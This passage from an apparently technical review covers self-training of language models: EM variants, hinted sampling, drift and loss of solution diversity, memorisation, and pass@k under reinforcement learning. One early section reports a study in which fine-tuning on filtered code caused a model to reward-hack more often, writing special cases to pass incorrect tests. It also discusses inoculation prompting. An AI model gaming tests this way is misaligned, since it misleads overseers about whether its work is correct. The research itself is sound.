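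The final version of TRICE does not train a guide. On BIG-Bench Hard, it starts its memory with rationales sampled with the answer as a hint. On GSM8K, doing this slowed convergence and gave worse results, so Phan and colleagues sampled the first rationales from the question alone. This result and STaR's small gain support the view of Lee and colleagues that a final answer gives little guidance for mathematical reasoning.

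### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

Hinted sampling is one way of generating text under one prompt and training on it under another. In all such cases, the importance weight is the text's probability under the training prompt divided by its probability under the sampling prompt. Leaving out this weight can transfer the sampling prompt's effect into the model, even when the filter rejects every output that prompt asked for.

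Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, demonstrated this with programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the incorrect one. The model wrote such solutions, which the researchers called hacks, 28% of the time. They drew ten samples per problem, used a language model to select solutions without hacks, and checked the results by hand. Then they removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the selected solutions.

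The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same solutions with the system prompt kept reduced hacking. The accepted code contained no hacks in either case, so the difference came from changing the prompt.

The filter had removed hacks from the code but not from the reasoning. Of the accepted rationales, 50% mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. In one, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that the test expected 20 when the answer was 0, considered adding a condition to get around this, and then wrote the correct function. A model without the system prompt would seldom write such a rationale, so its importance weight would be low, but unweighted fine-tuning gave it full weight.

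Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself even though the text does not visibly express the trait. To test this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. For every model, though, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. This suggests that the content of the rationales explains at least part of the effect.

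The dataset had only 146 samples, and the evidence for the effect comes only from this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues also did not train on the code without the rationales, which would have shown more directly whether the rationales caused the effect. They do not think this mechanism explains reward hacking in leading models.

Anthropic studied the opposite change, called inoculation prompting. When the training data contain an unwanted behaviour, such as code that cheats on tests, the developer adds an instruction to each training prompt requesting that behaviour. At test time the prompts are normal, and in the coding example the model then writes correct solutions. One explanation for both experiments is that fine-tuning does little to make a behaviour more likely under other prompts when the training prompt already accounts for it. Fine-tuning has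 to build the tendency into the model itself if the developer removes the instruction that produced the behaviour.

### Hints as targets for the model's own attempts

Much of the 2026 work on hints avoids training on hinted text. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) distinguishes three uses of a model that sees extra information during training. Such a model can supply a target for the ordinary model to imitate, a weight for the ordinary model's attempts, or the attempts themselves. STaR belongs to the third group, and so does the paper's own method, which trains on the hinted attempts with reinforcement learning.

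On-policy self-distillation belongs to the first group. The student writes an attempt from the question alone. The teacher, a copy of the same model with a worked solution in its prompt, only gives next-token probabilities at each position in that attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Failed attempts also provide a training signal, so the method seems well suited to problems on which no sample succeeds.

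The bias remains, however, because it is now in the target. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this research, describe the signal at each token as the log of the ratio of the token's probability with the solution to its probability without it. This ratio is the inverse of the per-token ratio in the importance weight, so self-distillation pulls the student towards text that only a hinted model would write, whereas exact EM would discount it. A teacher that has the solution does not need to hesitate, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to skip the searching and backtracking that it needs when no solution is available. Robert and Qader cite one study in which this lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms.

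Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested the method on hard problems in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. For three Qwen3 models, they selected competition problems on which 12 samples had produced no correct response. New attempts from the question alone succeeded 0% to 3% of the time. With the worked solution in the prompt, success rose to between 41% and 64%, while a solution to a different problem made almost no difference. An answer filter would accept all of the improved responses, but in a blind check, only 45.7% of them gave a self-contained derivation, and a third closely reproduced the supplied solution.

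The teacher was also bad at noticing mistakes. It flagged an error in the start of an attempt at most 25.5% of the time, even when it could see the solution. After training, the students succeeded more often on problems they could already solve but remained unreliable on those for which no correct response had been produced.

Qiu and Agarwal then removed the solution from the teacher's prompt to see how much it had contributed. Qwen3 models can write a long block of thinking before they respond, or skip it. The largest gains came when the teacher used this thinking mode and the student did not. In that setup, students whose teachers saw only the question scored higher than students whose teachers also saw the solution, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points for the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 1.4-point difference could be noise, but the other two are strong evidence that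 the gains came from the teacher's thinking mode rather than from the solution.

Less revealing hints may transfer better. *PreSO* (2026) found that compact hints led to more lasting gains than full solutions, and *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) proposes showing the teacher the structure of a solution instead of its full text. Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. Students scored 63.0 on a Chinese exam benchmark when the teacher had no extra information, 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints, and 59.5 when it had only the final answer, the hint STaR uses.

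## Drift and lost solutions when samples are few

Self-training can lose some of a problem's correct solutions even if the model solves the problem in every round. Exact EM fits the model to the whole posterior over rationales, which leaves the relative odds of correct solutions unchanged. In practice, the model is fitted to a handful of accepted attempts, and a correct solution missing from that sample contributes nothing to the refit. Statisticians have studied several versions of EM that replace the E-step with random samples. They differ mainly in whether the sampling noise eventually vanishes.

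### Three ways to run EM on samples

The original stochastic EM, which Celeux and Diebolt proposed in the mid-1980s, makes one draw per observation, as in the sampled version of the coin example. The new parameters depend only on the current ones and on fresh random draws, so the sequence is a Markov chain. The parameters keep moving instead of converging to a point. *The stochastic EM algorithm* (Nielsen, 2000) gives conditions under which the chain settles into a stationary distribution, meaning that after many rounds the chance of finding the parameters in any given region stops changing. With many observations, this distribution is roughly normal and centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate.

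The extra noise is modest in that setting. If half the information about a parameter is missing, one draw per observation adds a third to the maximum-likelihood estimate's variance, and it never adds more than half, however much information is missing. Using m draws per observation divides the addition by m, so ten draws add about 3% instead of a third.

Monte Carlo EM, which Wei and Tanner introduced in 1990, averages over many draws per observation. Averaging reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it if the number of draws stays fixed, so that number has to grow from round to round for the parameters to converge to a point. Fort and Moulines proved in 2003 that the algorithm then converges for curved exponential families, a broad class of classical statistical models.

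Stochastic approximation EM avoids the growing batches by keeping a running average. Delyon, Lavielle and Moulines (1999), in *Convergence of a Stochastic Approximation Version of the EM Algorithm*, update the E-step's estimate with each new draw z_k:

Q_k(θ) = Q_{k−1}(θ) + γ_k [ log P(z_k, y | x; θ) − Q_{k−1}(θ) ].

The M-step then maximizes Q_k. Old draws still count, but their weight shrinks over time. One draw per round is enough if the step sizes γ_k have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum, as with γ_k = 1/k. The first condition lets the parameters move as far as they need to, and the second limits the total noise. Delyon and colleagues prove that the parameters then approach the set of stationary points of the likelihood. The proof assumes exact posterior samples, a curved exponential family, and parameters that stay in a bounded region away from the edges of the parameter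 space. A language model meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem can guide the design of a training method but doesn't guarantee that it will converge.

Noise can also help. Delyon and colleagues show that, under further conditions, it keeps their algorithm from converging to saddle points. In the simulations in *On Stochastic Versions of the EM Algorithm*, stochastic EM did better than standard EM almost every time for some mixtures.

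### Which recipe resembles which

STaR is closest to stochastic EM because it accepts at most one rationale per problem, although its greedy decoding involves no random draw. ReST-EM and rejection-sampling fine-tuning resemble Monte Carlo EM because they use dozens of attempts per problem. But the number of attempts usually stays the same from round to round, so theory predicts that the noise will level off instead of vanishing.

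Lee and colleagues call their single-sample update Monte Carlo EM, but in Nielsen's terminology, drawing one sample per problem is stochastic EM. They also lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ over five rounds, and small, shrinking steps make the method more like stochastic approximation EM. Reinforcement learning that takes small steps on fresh samples also resembles it, as does TRICE. Phan and colleagues expect a decaying learning rate to reduce TRICE's bias.

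A method's name can obscure how little data is used to refit the model. In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) trained a model to write a principle, a short statement of how to improve a draft, before revising the draft. They call the method Monte Carlo EM. It samples several principles for each draft but keeps only the one whose revision comes closest to a reference response, and it drops the example if no revision beats the draft. This selection does not sample from the posterior, and it leaves at most one training example per draft, however many candidates the model wrote. The model improved over several rounds before its gains levelled off.

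### When a component receives no data

Unlike exact EM, stochastic EM can permanently lose a solution by chance. In the two-coin example, suppose the share of picks that went to coin A is also unknown and starts at one half. Stochastic EM assigns each of the four sets to one coin at random, using posteriors of 8/9, 8/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for coin A. There is a 3.7% chance that all four sets go to the same coin. The refit then puts the other coin's share at zero, so its posterior is zero in every later round and it never gets another set. Exact EM avoids this because it gives each coin fractional credit for every set.

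An absorbing state is one that a Markov chain can enter but not leave. Nielsen warns that absorbing states usually bias the estimates severely. The convergence theorem excludes them by requiring that any hidden value possible under one setting of the parameters be possible under all of them. A mixture component whose share (its mixing proportion) is zero breaks that rule. Nielsen suggests either restarting the chain when it reaches an absorbing state or restricting the M-step so that it cannot reach one. Celeux and Diebolt essentially used restarts in their 1993 analysis of mixing proportions.

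### Three solutions and four samples

Correct solutions can disappear in the same way. The following illustrative calculation, which is not a published result, assumes a tabular model that the developer refits perfectly to only the latest round's accepted attempts. The model writes solutions A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as it did after one round of exact EM in the earlier example. All three pass the filter, and the developer draws four samples per round.

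The chance that C appears in none of the four samples is 0.9⁴, or 66%. B is missing 24% of the time and A 3%. In 14% of cases, all four are the same solution. The refit gives a missing solution a probability of zero, which is an absorbing state because later rounds cannot sample that solution again.

Variety can be measured by the chance that two random samples differ, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it starts at 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. Each round with n accepted samples multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/n. At n = 4, the expected value falls by a quarter each round, from 0.54 to 0.41, then 0.30, then 0.23.

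| Accepted samples per round | Chance of missing C in the first round | Rounds until expected variety halves | Expected variety left after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 2.4 | 6% |
| 10 | 35% | 6.6 | 35% |
| 16 | 19% | 11 | 52% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 44 | 85% |

How quickly a problem loses solutions depends on the number of accepted attempts, n, not the total number of attempts. A problem with a success probability of 0.1 yields about six accepted attempts out of 64, so hard problems lose solutions faster than easy ones in the early rounds. ReST-EM also limits n by capping correct solutions at ten per problem, and the ten-sample row shows the effect for a tabular model.

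Drift leaves each solution's expected share unchanged, so A ends up as the only solution with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. Across a thousand similar problems, the mix of solutions would still be close to 60:30:10 even after every problem had settled on one. Low-temperature sampling instead pushes every problem towards its most common solution. To tell the two apart, a developer needs to look at both the variety within each problem and the mix across problems.

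The training objective doesn't change when solutions are lost, because every attempt passes throughout and p(x) is 1 whether the model produces three solutions or one. The split between A, B and C is therefore an unidentified parameter, meaning that the observed data can't determine it. Nielsen expects stochastic EM to keep the identified part of a model near its maximum-likelihood value while the unidentified part drifts like a random walk. Here, a solution's share stops drifting once it reaches 0 or 1.

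### Neutral drift

Biologists know this calculation as the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation of a fixed-size population is a random sample of the one before. Rare gene variants disappear by chance, even if they are no worse than common ones. This is called neutral drift, and geneticists call the variety measure above heterozygosity. In filtered self-training, the accepted attempts are the individuals and the solutions are the variants.

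Several recent papers describe training on model output in terms of drift. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets earlier findings of shrinking diversity in language models as drift towards a single variant. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that a simple learner retrained on samples of its own output reproduces the Wright–Fisher process exactly, including the factor of 1 − 1/n. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, separates drift, which can occur without a preference for any content, from selection, which happens when a filter determines what later models learn from.

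Most of this work studies text that nobody has checked for correctness. It also applies to filtered samples, because an answer filter removes failing solutions but doesn't favor one passing solution over another. In the tabular calculation, the relative frequencies of passing solutions therefore change only through drift.

When solutions differ only slightly in their acceptance rates, drift can outweigh selection. In Russo's two-option example, an exact round raises the better option's share by only half a percentage point. With four accepted samples, that share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points after one round. Reducing that standard deviation to half a point would take about 10,000 accepted samples. A loop with few accepted samples per round could therefore easily settle on the worse option.

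### Learners that pick the best fit

Drift favours no correct solution over another, but a learner with built-in preferences does. Cognitive scientists study such preferences through iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's speech and then supplies examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed iterated learning for learners who use Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the possible languages before hearing any speech, and updates it on the examples.

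The outcome depends on how learners choose a language from their updated probabilities. If they pick one at random in proportion to its probability, the first speaker's language eventually stops affecting the chain, and each language appears with its prior probability. If they always choose the most probable language, the chain is a form of stochastic EM, and it can favor languages with high prior probability more strongly than the prior does.

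A small calculation, not taken from their paper, shows how much the prior can be amplified when learners always choose the more probable language. The prior gives the first of two languages a probability of 60%. Speakers of the first language use form *a* 80% of the time and form *b* otherwise, while speakers of the second do the reverse. Each learner hears two utterances from one speaker in the previous generation, and picks the second language only after hearing *b* twice. That happens 4% of the time with a speaker of the first language and 64% of the time with a speaker of the second, so over many generations 90% of learners speak the first language. A prior of 51% would also lead to 90%. If learners instead chose at random in proportion to probability, the figures would be 60% and 51%.

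Fine-tuning resembles the learner who picks the best fit, because it produces a single set of weights. The pre-trained model and the training procedure act as the prior. If they make one style of solution slightly easier to learn, repeated rounds can turn a mild preference into a strong one, even when the filter accepts every style. Ren and colleagues applied this framework to language models in 2024, and their experiments with several models supported its predictions. In a real loop, styles that are harder to learn may therefore be more likely to disappear than the neutral calculation suggests.

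### Where real training departs from the calculation

In the tabular model, a solution missing from the training samples immediately drops to zero probability, which rarely happens in neural networks. Gilestro ran several kinds of network through repeated self-training and compared them with the exact drift process. Two sequence generators gave some probability to items missing from their training data, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Trained on images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty distinct modes to one within fifteen generations. Language models are sequence generators, which suggests they would also lose variety more slowly than drift predicts, but the ones tested were small.

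Whether diversity rises or falls can depend on how it is measured. In *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026), GPT-2 was trained on its own unfiltered text for nine rounds. In samples of equal length, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the starting model. But the chance that two randomly chosen words differed rose, largely because very common words such as "the" became less frequent. Drift alone should lower both measures. The model also became much worse at predicting human text, so the rise did not indicate a better model. Sampling only from the likelier tokens reduced diversity relative to unrestricted sampling in all ten settings tested. These runs measured the diversity of words rather than solutions and had no correctness filter, but they show that the sampling settings and the fit can matter as much as the sample size.

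Shared parameters slow the loss of general methods. Suppose method C works on a thousand problems and the model has one setting for how often it uses C. Four samples per problem then amount to 4,000 samples of that setting. Expected variety would fall by 0.025% per round instead of 25%, and C would almost never be missing from the samples. A trick that works on only one problem would still have only four samples per round. Real models fall between these extremes, so we should expect solutions peculiar to one problem to disappear before widely useful methods do.

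Lowering the learning rate reduces drift more than proportionally. Riis analysed rounds that each replace only a fraction a of the old text, and found that the variance of the resulting noise is proportional to a². If we treat a partial refit the same way, with a = 0.1 and four samples, expected variety falls by 0.25% per round. Ten rounds lose about 2.5%, a tenth of what one complete refit loses. A solution with a share of 0.10 that is missing from the samples drops only to 0.09, so it can still appear in the next round.

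Restarting from the base model has no effect in the tabular calculation, because a complete refit erases the starting point. With a partial refit, restarting pulls the model back towards its original mix of solutions. If every attempt still passes and fine-tuning moves each solution's share halfway from the base model's value to its share among the four accepted attempts, expected variety levels off at 92% of the base model's. If fine-tuning moves each share 90% of the way, it levels off at 48%. A loop that instead starts each round from the latest model and moves halfway loses 6% of its remaining variety every round, without levelling off.

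A restart does not protect against every source of loss. *Break Step* (2026) tested models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base weights each generation on 2,100 continuations that had passed a quality filter. The models still lost lexical diversity when every generation used the same random seed. Srivastava, Liu and Han found that changing the seeds removed this kind of rapid loss. The drift calculation assumes that the noise in each round is independent, so errors partly cancel. Over nine rounds, independent errors of equal size typically add up to three times a single error, whereas identical errors add up to nine times.

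### Remedies that follow from the theory

The remedy in Monte Carlo EM is to draw more samples, and the table can be used to estimate how many are enough. For a solution with a share of 0.1, it takes about 29 accepted samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Extra samples help most on problems with few accepted attempts.

Another way to limit drift is to take smaller steps in later rounds, as stochastic approximation EM does. If each round draws four samples and replaces 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of the old distribution, and so on, expected variety never falls below 85% of its starting value, because the squares of these fractions have a finite sum. Keeping every accepted attempt in the training set has a similar effect. In a tabular model refitted to the whole collection each round, expected variety levels off at 64% of its starting value. This protects solutions found in the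 first round, but C has a 66% chance of not being sampled in that round, and the model would then never produce it.

Adding solutions from outside the loop can restore lost ones. Geneticists call this immigration, and Gilestro derives its effect for a source that stays fixed across generations. When the outside examples are a small minority, one per generation preserves about two-thirds of the source's variety and ten preserve 95%, however many self-generated examples there are. The same formula gives 62% for one outside example alongside four self-generated ones. For filtered self-training, the source could be a set of human-written solutions or a large store of correct attempts from the base model.

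The outside examples have to cover what the developer wants to keep. In one of Gilestro's simulations, 1,000 items belonged to ten topics. Drawing all the real examples from one topic saved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same number of examples over all ten saved 7%. By the same logic, adding alternative solutions to one problem would do little to preserve a trick that works only on another.

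Nielsen's restricted M-step also has a counterpart in language-model training, a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model to the trained one. This penalty grows without limit as the trained model's probability for any of the base model's solutions approaches zero. The reverse divergence, from the trained model to the base model, stays finite when a solution disappears, so it protects solutions less strongly. Removing duplicate attempts gives every solution that appeared the same weight. This raises the share of rare solutions the loop has found, but the weights no longer match the posterior, and it cannot restore a solution that no sample contained.

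The easiest remedy is to run fewer rounds. A pipeline that filters once, like DeepSeek's, drifts for only one round. A theorem prover that trains on its own proofs over many rounds is at much greater risk of losing solutions, particularly if it keeps only one proof per theorem.

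## Memorised rationales and measured loss of variety

Drift removes solutions because the sample is small. The refit can also remove them by fitting the accepted attempts so closely that the model reproduces them word for word. A related problem occurs in Gaussian mixtures, where EM can fit a single data point too well.

### A curve that shrinks onto one point

A Gaussian mixture treats data as coming from several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and share of the data. Suppose a mixture has two curves with equal shares, one wide enough to cover all the data and the other centred on a single data point. At that point, the second curve contributes a density of about 0.2/σ, where σ is its standard deviation. This is 2 when σ is 0.1 and 200 when σ is 0.001, and it grows without limit as σ shrinks. The wide curve keeps the densities of the other points above a fixed positive level.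 The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and trying to maximise it leads to a useless description of the data. Practitioners usually set a minimum width or restart a curve that has collapsed onto a point.

A language model that memorises one rationale per problem also puts nearly all its probability on a single observed example. Unlike a density, which can be arbitrarily large, the probability of a text cannot exceed one, so the training likelihood has a maximum. Phan and colleagues point out that a model reaches this maximum, with p(x) = 1 throughout, if it recites one correct rationale for every training problem. A model that can solve the problems reaches the same maximum, so only testing on new problems can distinguish the two.

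A low fine-tuning loss can still be a warning sign, because the average loss per attempt cannot fall below the entropy of the accepted attempts, a measure of how varied they are. For a problem whose solutions A, B and C have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that minimum is 0.90. A loss near zero is possible only if almost every problem has a single distinct accepted attempt.

### Keeping only the best explanation

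Hard EM replaces the posterior with its most probable value,

z* = argmax_z P(z, y | x; θ),

and the M-step then treats z* as observed. In the coin example, the most probable coins for the four sets are A, A, B and B, which gives biases of 0.80 and 0.30. The same assignments are still the most probable under the new biases, so hard EM stops after one round, while exact EM continues to adjust. Hard EM maximizes the probability of the best explanation together with the answer. Exact EM maximizes the total over all explanations.

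When A is the most common of solutions A, B and C, hard EM always keeps only A and gives it a probability of 1 after one complete refit. Drift would sometimes leave B or C instead.

Greedy decoding approximates this choice, but it does not always find the most probable rationale. When its one attempt fails, the problem drops out of the training data, whereas hard EM would use the most probable correct rationale. Lowering the sampling temperature moves a loop gradually toward hard EM, as does best-of-n selection, which keeps one of several attempts. If a developer draws four accepted attempts and keeps the one with the highest probability under the model, A's share of the training data rises from 60% to 97%. Selecting by another criterion, such as the shortest proof, concentrates the data on the rationales that best meet it.

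### Memorisation in STaR and overfitting in ReST-EM

Phan and colleagues found strong signs of memorisation when they ran STaR on BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks had only 150 training problems. Each round trained for many steps on one fixed set of rationales. At the end of the last round, the loss for a complete rationale was below 0.06 on all 27 tasks and below 0.01 on 19 of them. A loss of 0.01 means the model assigns the whole rationale a probability of about 99%. Greedy decoding would then almost certainly reproduce the same rationales, the filter would accept them again, and the next round would train on the same data. These runs trained only the vectors placed before the prompt, so even a small set of trainable parameters was enough to reach these losses.

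STaR scored 62.0% on these tasks, while the same model trained to answer without a rationale scored 70.4%. Zelikman and colleagues had found the opposite order on CommonsenseQA, with 9,741 examples. Phan and colleagues suggest that the small training sets for these tasks explain the difference.

Greedy decoding and long training both contribute here, but drift does not, because greedy decoding involves no random draw. A developer could separate the effects of the two by keeping greedy decoding but shortening the training, or by keeping the long training but sampling several rationales at a temperature of 1. The comparison with TRICE cannot separate them, because TRICE also covers more problems and can learn from failures.

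The model could still give more than one response to a new question after memorising the training rationales. Phan and colleagues also tested majority voting, which samples 40 attempts and takes the most common answer. Voting can help only if the attempts differ. On GSM8K, it raised STaR's score from 53.5% to 60.1% and rejection sampling's from 77.9% to 87.0%. A model trained on human-written rationales gained the most, from 58.6% to 73.8%.

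ReST-EM is less likely to memorise a single rationale because it keeps up to ten per problem, but it can still overfit the problems. Singh and colleagues found that training performance rose steadily each round while test performance did not. On MATH, which has 7,500 training problems, most of the test gain came in the first round. On APPS, which has 2,342, the second round lowered accuracy on the test set and on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. They attribute the decline to APPS having fewer training problems.

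Repeated rounds helped somewhat on MATH. One round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. These gaps are small, and Singh and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat their runs and measure how much the results varied.

A version that continued from the latest model, instead of restarting from the base model, did about as well on APPS but substantially worse on HumanEval. Restarting therefore helped preserve skills outside the training task. But it cannot stop a model from overfitting problems that return every round, and the decline on APPS happened despite the restarts.

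### What the measures can detect

Most studies of variety report pass@k, averaged over a set of problems. When k is large, this is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all, or its coverage. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training raises one success probability to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

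Pass@k measures loss of variety only indirectly, because a model that always writes the same correct solution to a problem still passes every time. The loss appears on new problems where that solution's method fails. If only one other method works on a new problem, a model that uses it 10% of the time has a pass@64 of 99.9%, while a model that uses it 0.1% of the time has a pass@64 of 6%.

Other studies compare the attempts themselves, which can exaggerate the loss of variety because exact EM also makes attempts more alike by removing the wrong ones. The earlier model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and otherwise fails. If all its wrong attempts are different, two random attempts differ 89% of the time before training and 54% after one exact round, even though the odds between the correct solutions have not changed. Comparing only correct attempts avoids this problem.

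The possible causes of a real loss predict different responses to a change in the experiment:

| Cause | What should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Few accepted samples | Different random seeds lose different solutions, and more samples reduce the loss |
| Greedy or low-temperature sampling | Every seed favours the same common solution, and a temperature of 1 reduces the loss |
| Memorisation | The loss grows with repeated training on the same attempts and shrinks when problems are new |
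| Problem weighting | Changing the weights alone changes which problems the model can solve |
| Shared parameters | Adding or removing other training problems changes the variety on this one |

### Before and after filtered self-training

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) provides the most direct test. They ran one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using competitive-programming problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They varied both the number of samples per problem and the temperature. The results below are for test problems of the same difficulty, averaged over three training seeds.

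| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.5% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 samples, standard temperature | 0.7% | 4.9% | 19.8% |
| 4 samples, temperature 1.5 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 22.4% |
| 64 samples, standard temperature | 1.0% | 6.3% | 21.5% |
| 64 samples, temperature 1.5 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 23.0% |
| 4 listed approaches, correct solutions | 4.1% | 14.3% | 30.2% |
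| 4 listed approaches, incorrect solutions | 3.3% | 12.5% | 29.1% |

Ordinary sampling raised pass@1 every time. With four samples at the standard temperature, it lowered pass@64 by 2.1 points, and raising either the temperature or the number of samples recovered most or all of that loss. This pattern is expected if small samples and low temperature reduce variety, but the effects are small. On two other programming benchmarks, the same four-sample model matched the original's pass@64 of 5.2%. The main shortage was of solved problems, since four samples solved only 42 of the 1,833 training problems. Drift between solutions to one problem is also an unlikely explanation for the loss, because problems this hard rarely yield more than one success.

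For the last two rows, Gurung and colleagues sampled differently. The model first listed several approaches to a problem, then wrote a solution following each one as if it had thought of the approach unprompted. They fine-tuned on these solutions with the instruction removed. In EM terms, the training data came from the wrong distribution and had no importance weights, yet pass@64 rose by more than eight points. Even fine-tuning on the incorrect solutions raised it by seven points, which EM cannot explain because it gives rejected attempts zero weight. The choice of problems probably increased the benefit, since the model's usual approach had nearly always failed on them.

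Coverage also rose in Singh and colleagues' experiments, where the large PaLM 2 model had a higher pass@k after ReST-EM than the base model at every k they tested. The gap was usually largest at k = 1. Accuracy on MATH with majority voting over 64 samples rose from 44.0% to 48.8%. Keeping up to ten solutions per problem, running few rounds and restarting from the base model should help preserve variety, while sampling at a temperature of 0.7 should reduce it. No experiment varied these choices and measured their effect on pass@k.

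Other supervised training has clearly reduced variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that pass@k can deteriorate during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as a model's responses converge on a single line of reasoning. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning improved both pass@1 and pass@k on several mathematics datasets, whereas stopping early or changing the temperature improved one measure but worsened the other. The loss develops during the fit, so memorisation and shared parameters are both plausible causes. Averaging could recover the alternatives missing from the late model's responses because the early checkpoint still contained them.

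Temperature has a clearer effect in loops without a filter. When Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own text for nine rounds, all four of his diversity measures fell if the text was sampled at a temperature of 0.70, and all four rose at 1.25. In between, the results were mixed. The chance that two random words differ fell only at temperatures below about 0.96, while the number of distinct words fell at temperatures up to about 1.04. Fine-tuning on human text could also move the measures in different directions even as the model improved, so a change in one measure near a temperature of 1 is weak evidence of damage.

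### Coverage under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides more measurements, although unlike filtered self-training it also learns from failures, and it usually takes smaller steps than a complete refit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained using rewards for automatically checked answers, across several model families and algorithms. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models solved more problems when both had many. The paper concludes that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models. This pattern alone is compatible with every cause in the table above.

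*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to isolating one cause. It trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for 50 passes through the data, with 128 attempts per problem at a temperature of 1. Only the training objective differed between these runs:

| Objective | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 33.2% | 60.3% | 75.0% | 83.4% |
| PKPO, which optimizes pass@16 | 30.7% | 53.6% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
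| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 31.1% | 42.4% | 48.1% | 51.6% |
| GRPO | 29.3% | 40.1% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| RLOO | 27.5% | 38.8% | 44.6% | 48.5% |

The scores differ by less than six points at pass@1 and by almost 35 at pass@1024. GRPO and RLOO fell far below the original model's pass@k, while MaxRL stayed above it for much of the training. Temperature and the number of attempts were the same in every run, so neither can explain the gap. Problem weighting is a much better explanation. Training with a weight of 1/√p, which favours hard problems less strongly than MaxRL does, scored about 20% below MaxRL at pass@2048. Memorisation may have added to the decline under GRPO and RLOO, which worsened as the model repeated the same problems.

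The paper's maze experiment largely rules out memorisation as a necessary cause. One set of runs used 640,000 training mazes from a pool of a million, so few mazes, if any, had to repeat. GRPO still reached only 39.6% at pass@1 and 43.0% at pass@256. This small gap means the model solved most mazes either nearly every time or almost never. MaxRL reached 84.4% and 94.3%.

PKPO complicates the weighting explanation. The slope of pass@16 is 16(1 − p)^15, so PKPO gives almost no weight to easy problems and much more to hard ones. But its maze scores were nearly flat, from 74.5% at pass@1 to 77.9% at pass@256, and it scored lower than MaxRL on pass@16 in both mazes and GSM8K. Extra weight on hard problems is apparently not enough. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that MaxRL benefits from combining signals from every k, but does not test this.

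The loss was smaller with larger models. The paper's two Qwen3 models trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. GRPO again lowered pass@k at large k. MaxRL achieved higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight model-benchmark combinations, and needed as little as a twentieth of GRPO's samples to reach the same coverage.

On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once in 4,096 attempts each. The model trained with GRPO also solved 23, losing one problem and gaining another. The model trained with MaxRL solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved, but it solved those three in only 15 of 12,288 attempts. A base model with a true success rate of 1 in 4,096 on a problem would fail all 4,096 attempts 37% of the time. The paper also reports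 stronger evidence that these solutions were unusual for the base model, which assigned them a much lower probability per token than it did its own incorrect attempts.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, found a similar trade-off in models that process both images and text. Trained models were more accurate with one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to four. On geometry problems, one trained model always set up equations, while its base model sometimes checked the candidate answers instead. The average distance between numerical representations of the responses fell sharply in the first 20 steps of GRPO training.

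Memorising particular problems cannot explain such an early fall, because the whole run covered only about half the training set. Drift in small steps is also an unlikely cause, because it would be slow. A more plausible explanation is a tendency that many problems share and that spreads quickly through the model's common parameters. However, the measure included wrong responses, and it could also fall if the model merely adopted a uniform style. Measuring the distance between correct responses, after removing differences in format, would better estimate how many strategies had disappeared.

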